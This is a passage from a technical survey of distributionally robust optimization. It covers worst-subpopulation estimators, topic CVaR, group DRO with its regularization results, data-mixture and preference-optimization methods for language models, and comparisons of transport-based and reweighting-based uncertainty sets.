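$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta)_+\big] = \sup_{h:\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]} \mathbb{E}\big[h(X)(\ell-\eta)\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the fraction of people with input $x$ whom the adversary admits to the group. The fraction cannot depend on the label. In a finite sample where no input repeats, though, the adversary could still admit exactly the examples with high losses, and the restriction would have no effect.

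A smoothness assumption solves this. The loss and the conditional risk may each change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the adversary's weights must also vary gradually between nearby inputs. One unlucky outcome among many similar people then has little influence, but a whole region of high losses still counts. The method reduces to ERM when $L = 0$ and approaches DRO over individual examples as $L$ grows.

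The assumption requires a meaningful distance between inputs. It fails if members of a minority have inputs close to the majority's but a very different expected loss. It also makes learning slow in high dimension. The method minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the version used for most experiments, the error in minimizing this bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ samples with $d$-dimensional inputs. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data. The proof relies on the Wasserstein distance between sample and population, which shrinks slowly for the reasons given earlier.

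That rate may be pessimistic. For a fixed model, the estimate becomes a valid upper bound with an error of order $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension. In simulations with 50 dimensions, the method outperformed both ERM and DRO over individual examples when trained on more than about 1,000 examples. Computation is a more immediate obstacle. Li and colleagues point out that each gradient step requires solving a convex problem with $n^2$ variables, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples.

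On COMPAS, Duchi and colleagues split the test data into two groups in seven ways, such as by age or sex, and recorded the error rate of the worse group each time. ERM's rates were between 37.5% and 44.6%. DRO over individual examples raised them by 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the version. With $L = 0.001$, the new method lowered six of the seven rates by 1.1 to 2.6 points and raised the other by 0.4. The gains are small, but they support the diagnosis that the original method performed poorly because of noise in individual outcomes.

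The relationship between inputs and labels may also vary between groups. Two groups with the same recorded crimes may reoffend at different rates because of income or location, which the dataset omits. Duchi and colleagues allow for these hidden factors by assuming that they change the conditional risk by at most $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ gives the adversary more freedom to choose examples by their outcomes, and in the limit the method again becomes DRO over individual examples. The developer has to choose $\delta$ because the data do not determine the right value.

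### Measuring the worst subpopulation for a fixed model

Evaluating a finished model is easier than training a new one. Li and colleagues measure a model's highest average loss on any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, where the developer chooses which attributes $A$ can define a group. This worst-case loss is the CVaR of $\mu(A) = \mathbb{E}[\ell\mid A]$. If $A$ includes the whole example, it is the CVaR of individual losses. Using only a few demographic attributes gives a less pessimistic result.

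Since nobody observes $\mu$, Li and colleagues divide the evaluation data into folds and do the following for each:

1. On the other folds, fit a regression $\hat\mu$ that predicts the model's loss from the attributes, and estimate the threshold $\hat q$ that separates the highest fraction $\alpha$ of its predictions.
2. On the current fold, compute the CVaR of the predicted losses.
3. Add $\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(A_i)\ge\hat q\}\,(\ell_i-\hat\mu(A_i))$, where $m$ is the number of examples in the fold.

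The final estimate is the average over the folds. The correction in step 3 replaces the predicted losses of the selected group with its actual losses, so the estimate is close to the average held-out loss of the group that the regression identifies as worst. Small errors in choosing the group have little effect on the estimate, because the examples wrongly included or left out have expected losses near the threshold.

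If the regression's largest error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$ and the expected losses have a positive density at the threshold, the estimate's error is approximately normal and shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Li and colleagues also prove bounds for finite samples, including one that depends on the number of attributes only through the regression's held-out error. These bounds contain an unspecified constant, so they don't give a numerical guarantee.

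If the regression predicts losses poorly, the estimate is too low, because the group it selects has a lower loss than the true worst group. In a small sample, the confidence interval does not account for this error. Anyone who uses the estimate for a safety decision should check that the regression predicts losses well.

Li and colleagues compared four models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients, allowing every recorded feature to define a group. A linear model performed about as well as more complex ones, even on the worst 5% of patients. But for all four models, the loss on that 5% was as much as six times the average loss.

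They also compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, all four were 59% to 61% accurate. A model based on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had the lowest loss on the worst subpopulations, although another model had a lower average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, both overall (56%, against 51% to 53% for the others) and in Africa (38%, against 31% to 33%). The estimated loss on the worst subpopulations thus predicted which model would do best on later data, but the researchers compared only four models and had included CLIP because of its reputation for robustness.

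*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets the developer hold some characteristics of the population fixed. For a model that diagnoses sepsis, the developer might test what happens if doctors order a blood test for different patients while the patient population stays the same. The adversary then selects a group by who received the test, but the group must have the same demographics and disease rate as the full dataset. Ordinary covariate shift would also let the adversary choose older or sicker patients.

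Their estimator resembles that of Li and colleagues, but its threshold can depend on the fixed variables. Li and colleagues argue that errors in this threshold bias the estimate and that the proof to the contrary is wrong. Whatever the merits of the proof, a direct calculation supports the estimator. For a group with share $s$, its expected value contains the terms

$$\eta + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\mu\ge\eta\}(\mu-\eta)\big].$$

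At the correct threshold, a fraction $s$ of the expected losses lie above $\eta$. Raising $\eta$ slightly then increases the first term by as much as it reduces the second, so a small error in the threshold has no first-order effect, provided the expected losses have a density there.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. The rate was also 23% in the subpopulation on which the model performed worst among those making up 39% of the first hospital's data. The model's estimated accuracy on this subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which fell well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

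The theory predicts only that accuracy at the second hospital should be no lower than the worst case, so the close match may be partly luck. Accuracy is also a weak measure here. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, and the method keeps that rate fixed, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in every subpopulation.

None of these estimates covers groups that are missing from the evaluation data. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (*BREEDS*, 2020) trained image classifiers on some kinds of object in a broad class and tested them on others, such as dog breeds absent from training. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people performed almost as well on the new kinds as on the old.

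## Restricting the set to topics and labelled groups

A developer usually has some idea of which subpopulations could plausibly make up the test data. A language model trained on news and restaurant reviews might end up serving only people who read reviews, but nobody will use it only on the most garbled sentences in the training data. If the training distribution is a mixture of $m$ meaningful groups $P_1,\dots,P_m$, the developer can let the adversary change their shares and nothing else:

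$$\mathcal{P}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}.$$

The distribution within each group stays fixed, so the adversary loses most of its ability to put extra weight on outliers. For example, if 1% of the labels in every group are wrong, then 1% are wrong in every mixture of the groups.

### Topics found by clustering

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied this idea to text. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 32 equally likely ones. A model trained on Yelp reviews alone had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When Yelp made up 10% of the training sentences and news the rest, the perplexity rose to 43. Every mixture contained the same 500,000 Yelp sentences, but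 the number of training steps was also fixed, so the model saw each review less often when news was added.

Oren and colleagues' method needs no topic labels because a standard clustering algorithm, latent Dirichlet allocation, sorts the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain. If topic $z$ has a share $p_z$ of the training data, the adversary can raise that share to at most $p_z/\alpha$. They call the resulting objective topic CVaR.

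They also had to change the loss, because some topics are harder to predict than others. Suppose the best possible model has a loss of 5.0 on news and 3.5 on reviews, while the current model has losses of 5.1 and 4.2. An adversary that maximizes the ordinary loss puts its weight on news, where training can gain only 0.1. Topic CVaR instead uses the baselined loss

$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p_\theta(x),$$

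where $p(x\mid z)$ is the true probability of sentence $x$ within topic $z$ and $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's. Its average over a topic is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. In the example the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.7, so the weight goes to reviews.

Because $p(x\mid z)$ is unknown, Oren and colleagues estimate each topic's difficulty with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one. A bigram model is far from the best possible, but this doesn't matter if it falls short by the same amount on every topic.

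Training alternates between the topic weights and the model:

1. Update the estimate of each topic's share and a running average of its loss.
2. Starting with the topic that has the highest loss, give each topic its maximum weight $p_z/\alpha$ until the weights add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the current example, multiplied by its topic's weight divided by $p_z$.

Suppose three topics have shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and baselined losses of 60, 40 and 30. At $\alpha=0.2$, the first topic gets a weight of 0.5, the second gets the remaining 0.5, and the third gets nothing. Steps on the first topic are five times as large as usual, and steps on the second are 2.5 times as large. In practice, Oren and colleagues kept every step-size multiplier at 0.1 or more so that no topic dropped out.

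On the mixture with 10% Yelp, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing half of the increase caused by adding news. It performed nearly as well as a version given the source corpus of each sentence. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, the improvement was 4 points.

The restriction to topics was essential. When the adversary could choose any set of sentences at $\alpha=0.2$, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture, because the worst set can consist of disfluent sentences unlike any real test data. When the adversary was restricted to topics but no baseline was used, the model concentrated almost entirely on news and did poorly on reviews.

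The guarantee does not strictly cover the main result. Training became unstable at low $\alpha$, so Oren and colleagues used 0.2 whenever Yelp's share was below that. Going from 10% Yelp to 100% multiplies its share by ten, but $\alpha=0.2$ allows only a factor of five. Still, the results were not very sensitive to $\alpha$. Poor choices raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, and on the 10% mixture every value they tried beat ordinary training.

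### Known groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assume that every training example comes with a group label and allow every mixture of the groups. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the adversary reaches that value by putting all the weight on the worst group:

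$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO minimizes this maximum. There is no $\alpha$ to choose, and a group with 50 examples counts as much as one with 50,000.

Sagawa and colleagues chose groups to counter spurious correlations, which hold for most of the training data but not in general. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network can then do well on average by using the background. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. Each combination of label and misleading attribute forms a group, which gives four groups for each image dataset and six for MultiNLI.

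| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | blond men | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | sentence follows and contains a negation | 1,521 |

The training algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an example from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step multiplied by $q_g$. Groups with high losses gradually gain weight, whereas topic CVaR recomputes the worst weights from scratch each time. Maintaining the group weights adds less than 5% to the running time. For convex losses, the error after $T$ steps is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the bound grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Going from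 4 groups to 64 multiplies the number of steps needed for the same bound by at least 256.

### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet50 networks on images and pretrained BERT networks on text. The table gives accuracies in percent for ordinary settings, a much stronger penalty on large weights, and early stopping. For the image networks, early stopping meant a single pass over the data.

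| Setting | Average, test: ERM / DRO | Worst group, training: ERM / DRO | Worst group, test: ERM / DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 97.3 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 94.8 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
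| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 82.5 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With ordinary settings on CelebA, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. Both networks fit almost every training example, including the blond men, but misclassified most blond men in the test set.

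A model with zero loss on every training example is optimal for both objectives, and one with a very small loss is nearly optimal for both. Since losses are never negative, the average loss $\bar L$ is at least $s_gL_g$ for a group $g$ with a share $s_g$ of the training data, so

$$\max_g L_g\le\frac{\bar L}{\min_g s_g}.$$

The smallest CelebA group is about 1/117 of the data, so an average training loss of 0.0001 limits the worst group's training loss to about 0.012. The groups then differ in how well the network generalizes to new examples from each, which neither the average nor the worst-group training loss measures.

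A strongly regularized network can't fit every training example, so raising accuracy on some groups lowers it on others. Under ERM, the small groups lose accuracy, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 60.0% to 21.3% or 6.7%. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high for every group. Because regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, the small groups do well on new images too, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA reaches 88.3%.

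Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the training loss vanishes, because two training runs can both end near zero loss and still produce different networks. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even with ordinary settings. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement when the training loss vanishes, which is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI. The stronger penalty did not help BERT, which improved only with early stopping.

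Even a regularized network generalizes less well to a small group. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples and $C$ is a tuned constant. At $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and less than 0.06 to the loss of the largest, so training gives the smallest group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

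### Group DRO and balanced sampling

Comparing the methods under equally strong regularization favors group DRO, because that regularization hurts ERM's performance. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately and included a simpler method that trains on equal numbers of examples from every group. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
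|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, balanced sampling achieves almost 90% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. On MultiNLI it does worse than ERM, probably because it overemphasizes a rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO adjusts each group's weight according to its loss instead of fixing it by group size. Group DRO's average accuracy is 1.4 to 3.5 points below ERM's.

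Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Those weights could in principle replace group DRO, but finding them means solving the group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. They construct a case with two data points and a one-parameter model in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

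All these results also rely on group labels in the validation data, since Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. For Waterbirds, they built a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

### Groups that nobody listed

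Using the smaller set requires the developer to name the groups in advance. If a listed group has an error rate of 10%, the model may be wrong on every member of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of it. Group DRO uses only the listed group's average error, so its guarantee does not cover a test set drawn from that subgroup alone.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests such shifts by changing the make-up of the minority group, such as its mix of bird species in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. On CelebA, the PDE method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method before the shift, but lost about 34.7% after it. The paper proposes ambiguity sets that allow changes within groups as well as between them, which restores some of the adversary's freedom.

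Group DRO can help even when the supplied groups are not exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the label for sex and supplied five other attributes, including lipstick and glasses. Together with hair colour, these define 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a good proxy for sex in this dataset, so the experiment gives little evidence about groups with no such proxy.

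No choice of weights helps with groups absent from the training data, such as the unseen dog breeds on which Santurkar and colleagues tested their classifiers. They recovered only part of the lost accuracy by retraining the last layer on examples from the new groups.

### With and without group labels

Many methods since 2019 have aimed to use fewer group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sorts them by whether they need group labels for all the data, for some of it (often only the validation set), or for none. It also cites a benchmark study that found that optimizing for the worst class can be surprisingly effective when the groups are unknown. This requires no extra labelling, because every classification dataset already has class labels.

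ERM still leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports ERM's worst-group accuracy on nine benchmarks, ranging from 35.0% on the image dataset NICO++ to 82.1% on MetaShift. Its figure for CelebA is 57.6%, ten points higher than in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, so gains over ERM are hard to compare across papers.

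Running one method with and without group labels gives a cleaner measure of how much the labels help. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) does this for networks pretrained on tabular data. Averaged over five benchmarks and three runs, its method had a worst-group accuracy of 72.57% with estimated groups and 73.66% with the true ones, so the labels added about one percentage point. Group DRO with the true groups reached 71.79%. In the earlier CivilComments results, by contrast, CVaR did far worse than a method that used group labels, though those two methods also differed in other ways. Estimated groups can probably replace true ones only where the data make the groups easy to find.

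### Mixtures of training data for language models

Language models train on text from many sources, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. The sources provide ready-made groups. DoReMi, a method from 2023, chooses the source weights $w_k$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\max_w\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[\ell_\theta(x)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big],$$

where $D_k$ is the text from source $k$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model. The reference model does the job of the bigram baseline in topic CVaR. DoReMi raises the weights of sources with a high excess loss at every step and uses the average weights over the whole run as the final mixture. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out a practical problem. Pretraining usually processes each text only once, so the loss estimates are noisy and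 the weights oscillate. Reaching a stable mixture may require a large part of the corpus.

*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) separates the groups to protect from the data to train on. The groups are target tasks, such as six reasoning benchmarks, and the worst task is the one whose loss is falling most slowly relative to its current level. Every 100 steps, the algorithm raises the weights of the slowest tasks, then raises the share of the training sources whose gradients would help these tasks most. This requires about 15% more gradient computations.

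A model with 0.7 billion parameters trained with GRAPE on 7.8 billion tokens averaged 49.56% on the six benchmarks, compared with 48.11% when every source had an equal share. DoGE, an earlier method that gives all tasks the same weight, averaged 48.72% but did worse than equal shares on three tasks. GRAPE did at least as well as equal shares on all six, though the two differed by only 0.01 points on the logic test LogiQA. The lowest scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so they are weak evidence of how well the method protects the hardest tasks. GRAPE also sets its weights using validation data from the same benchmarks, so tasks outside that set have no influence on the mixture.

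### Noisy losses in distillation

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, used group DRO at a later stage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to imitate three specialized teachers, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The student generates its own responses, and the loss for each subject measures how far the student's next-word probabilities are from those of that subject's teacher.

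Group DRO in its standard form had trouble even with only three groups:

- The worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps. Leaving out sudden spikes, the gap between the worst and second-worst was smaller than the noise more than half the time.
- A burst in the loss for code raised its weight from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed until training ended. Because each update multiplies the previous weights, a single extreme value affects all later ones.
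- Teachers differ in the typical size of their loss. When Chen and colleagues used the raw loss, the whole budget eventually went to code, although instruction following had slipped furthest from its own best level.

Their repaired version first divides the budget according to each subject's recent progress, ignoring differences small enough to be noise and limiting the effect of spikes. It then shifts the shares towards subjects that have fallen below their own best level. The repaired version averaged 32.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 32.1% for the best earlier method based on progress, 31.9% for standard group DRO and 30.5% for a fixed mixture.

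Little of that last gain comes from DRO. When Chen and colleagues removed only the shift towards worsening subjects, the average was still 32.9%. Scores fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points on five benchmarks and rose by 1.0 on one for instruction following. This was a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the result suggests that handling noisy estimates carefully mattered more than protecting the worst group.

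### Preferences of different groups of users

Developers also train language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. If groups of users disagree, minimizing the average loss favours the majority. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs directly. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss of a model $\pi$ is

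$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss falls as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest average DPO loss of any group, with multiplicative updates like those of Sagawa and colleagues. On survey data about global opinions, this improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the differences between groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they also describe a compromise between the worst-case and average objectives.

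They add a description of the group to each prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. In Waterbirds and CelebA, by contrast, the network doesn't receive the group label at test time. If a model must give everyone the same answer, the best it can produce is a compromise, like the midpoint between the users at −1 and +1 in the earlier toy population.

MaxMin-RLHF, another worst-group method, learns a separate model of each group's preferences and then trains the language model to satisfy the least satisfied group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF also performs significantly worse when some groups have much less data than others, and proposes using data from all groups together to learn the traits they share.

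In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters predicted or ranked the answers that different countries or US demographic groups would give to survey questions. The paper compares three ways of combining the groups' scores into a single reward: the average, the lowest score, and a combination with adaptive weights. With adaptive weights, a group whose past scores are 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and no group's weight falls to zero. Once the scores are nearly equal, the method switches to the plain average.

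Adaptive weighting raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On the data from different countries, it also gave the worst group a higher score than training on the lowest score did for all three models, probably because the lowest score carries information about only one group at a time. The results for US groups were more mixed. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers, training on the lowest score gave a higher score than adaptive weighting for the worst group (0.294 against 0.285) but a lower one for the average group (0.434 against 0.499). When the smallest model predicted answers, training on the lowest score had the better average, 0.823 against 0.780.

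Srewa and colleagues used another model's predictions of each group's survey answers as that group's preferences, in both training and testing. The trained model could therefore score well for a group without serving it well, if the other model predicts that group's views badly.

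## What each threat model protects against, and sets that combine them

Group DRO and adversarial training give separate guarantees because their uncertainty sets contain different distributions. A speech recognizer trained with group DRO may do well on every listed accent and still fail when somebody adds faint noise designed to cause errors. Training on such noise instead may prevent those failures, but the recognizer may still mistranscribe most speakers with a rare accent.

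### Inputs, labels and attackers

Reweighting never produces an input that was absent from the data. Under the χ² and Kullback-Leibler divergences, a distribution that puts any probability on a new point is infinitely far from the original one, even if the new point is right next to an old one. Brightening every photograph in a dataset by one step on the 0–255 scale will therefore generally put the dataset outside any χ² or Kullback-Leibler ball of finite radius around the original.

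Staib and Jegelka (2019) point out that this also matters when no shift occurs. Such a ball around $n$ training examples almost never contains the population, because the population includes examples that nobody has collected. The worst-case loss over the ball therefore doesn't automatically bound the loss on new data. Duchi and Namkoong address this by proving that the worst-case loss on the sample is close to the worst-case loss on the population.

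Some divergences do allow new points. Under the general definition in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023), this depends on how fast $f(t)$ grows. If $f(t)/t$ approaches a finite limit, as it does for total variation, the adversary can put a limited share of the probability on new points. The divergence is the same however far those points are from the data, so the adversary picks the most damaging input anywhere in the space. This models gross errors in the data better than it models small perturbations.

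A transport ball contains new inputs but makes shifts between distant groups expensive. Suppose two groups are at least $D$ apart and one group's share rises by $\delta$ at the expense of the other. Any transport plan has to carry at least $\delta$ of the probability across the gap, so

$$W_p \ge \delta^{1/p}D, \qquad\text{and a ball of radius } \epsilon \text{ allows at most}\quad \delta \le (\epsilon/D)^p.$$

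With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $D = 10$, the share can rise by 5 percentage points for $p = 1$, by 0.25 points for $p = 2$, and not at all for $p = \infty$. A cap of $1/\alpha$ on the density ratio lets any group with a share of at least $\alpha$ grow to 100%, however far away it is.

The two sets also treat labels differently. If the transport cost of changing a label is infinite, every distribution in the transport ball has the original label proportions. Suppose 10% of the patients in a hospital's training data have a disease, and an outbreak raises this to 30%. The ball doesn't cover the outbreak, even if sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Reweighting does cover it if density ratios up to 3 are allowed. With a finite label cost, the adversary can relabel healthy patients as sick, so the developer gets protection against wrong diagnoses rather than against an outbreak.

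The pointwise adversary reasonably represents an attacker who can edit each input and knows enough about the model to choose a damaging edit. Subpopulation shifts usually happen without an attacker, such as when a company enters a new market. But an attacker who can't edit inputs may still be able to select them. A spammer who drafts thousands of messages and sends only the ones that pass a filter is reweighting the drafts. If 1% pass, the density ratio of sent messages to drafts is 100 for those messages and 0 for the rest.

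A model that makes almost no errors under the pointwise adversary is safe from both threats. If a model's error rate under attack is $V$, its error rate in any group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data is at most $V/\alpha$, even under attack. Current models are too inaccurate for this bound to help much. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench's 8/255 leaderboard still misclassifies about 25% of images under attack, so the bound doesn't rule out that it misclassifies every member of a group that makes up a fifth of the data.

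### Two classifiers with opposite weaknesses

Suppose two classifiers each label ten examples. The margin of an example is its distance from the decision boundary, negative if the classifier gets it wrong. Classifier A has a margin of 0.3 on all ten examples. Classifier B has a margin of 3 on eight of them and −3 on the other two. The adversary can either move inputs with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.5$ or choose any subpopulation with at least a fraction $\alpha = 0.2$ of the data.

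| Worst-case error rate | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0% | 20% |
| Pointwise adversary | 100% | 20% |
| $W_2$ ball | 100% | 22.8% |
| Worst subpopulation | 0% | 100% |
| Worst subpopulation, with pointwise perturbation | 100% | 100% |

A makes no errors on the original inputs, so it has zero error on every subpopulation, but a small movement pushes every example across its boundary. Movement barely affects B. Even with the shared $W_2$ budget, the adversary can move only $0.25/9 \approx 2.8\%$ of the probability a distance of 3. But B's two errors make up a fifth of the data, so they form a permitted subpopulation on which B is always wrong.

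The same reversal occurs with the hinge loss, which developers can train on. If the classifier's score is the example's signed distance from the boundary, an example with margin $m$ has a hinge loss of $\max(0, 1-m)$. Under classifier C, eight examples each have a margin of 1.3 and a loss of 0, and two each have a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 1.5.

| Worst-case hinge loss | Classifier A | Classifier C |
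|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Pointwise adversary | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| $W_2$ ball | 1.20 | 0.568 |
| $W_1$ ball | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| CVaR with pointwise perturbation | 1.20 | 2.00 |

The pointwise adversary reduces all of C's margins by 0.5, so the eight correct examples have a loss of 0.2 each and the two errors have a loss of 2 each. The average loss is $0.8\cdot0.2 + 0.2\cdot2 = 0.56$. The $W_2$ adversary raises the average loss slightly more by moving some examples further than others. Moving a correct example by up to 0.3 adds no loss, because its loss stays at zero until its margin falls below 1. The adversary therefore moves the two errors and about 62% of the probability on the correct examples by 0.6, and doesn't move the rest. The $W_1$ adversary uses its whole budget on the two errors and moves each by 2.5.

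ERM and all three transport objectives select C, while CVaR selects A. Even the $W_1$ loss of 0.80 is only about half of C's loss on its worst subpopulation, so a developer who reported it as a general bound under distribution shift would badly underestimate the loss on that group.

The last row gives the CVaR of the perturbed losses, which is the exact worst case over all distributions that an adversary can reach by choosing a subpopulation and then moving each member by up to 0.5. A does better on this measure because its losses are equal across examples, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting among them.

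### Adversarial training and spurious features

These classifiers were given, and a training method might in principle improve both kinds of robustness. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make models rely more on spurious correlations, which subpopulation shifts often break.

Their theory concerns linear regression with Gaussian data. Core features determine the target, apart from some noise, while spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. An adversary can change the input by any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. For a model with weights $\theta$, the worst such change raises the absolute error by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The expected squared error under attack is then

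$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the root-mean-square error without an attack. Adversarial training will therefore accept some extra error in exchange for a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$, and spreading the weights over more features can make that norm smaller.

Suppose the target equals a core feature $x$, and a spurious feature $s$ equals $x$ throughout the training data. Linear models with weights $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ then make identical predictions on that data. The norm of the weights that limits how much an $\ell_2$ attack can change a prediction is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. For an $\ell_1$ attack, the corresponding norms are 1 and 0.5. Training against either attack therefore selects the second model. If $s$ later becomes independent of $x$ with the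 same variance, the second model's mean squared error is half the variance of the target, while the first model still makes no errors.

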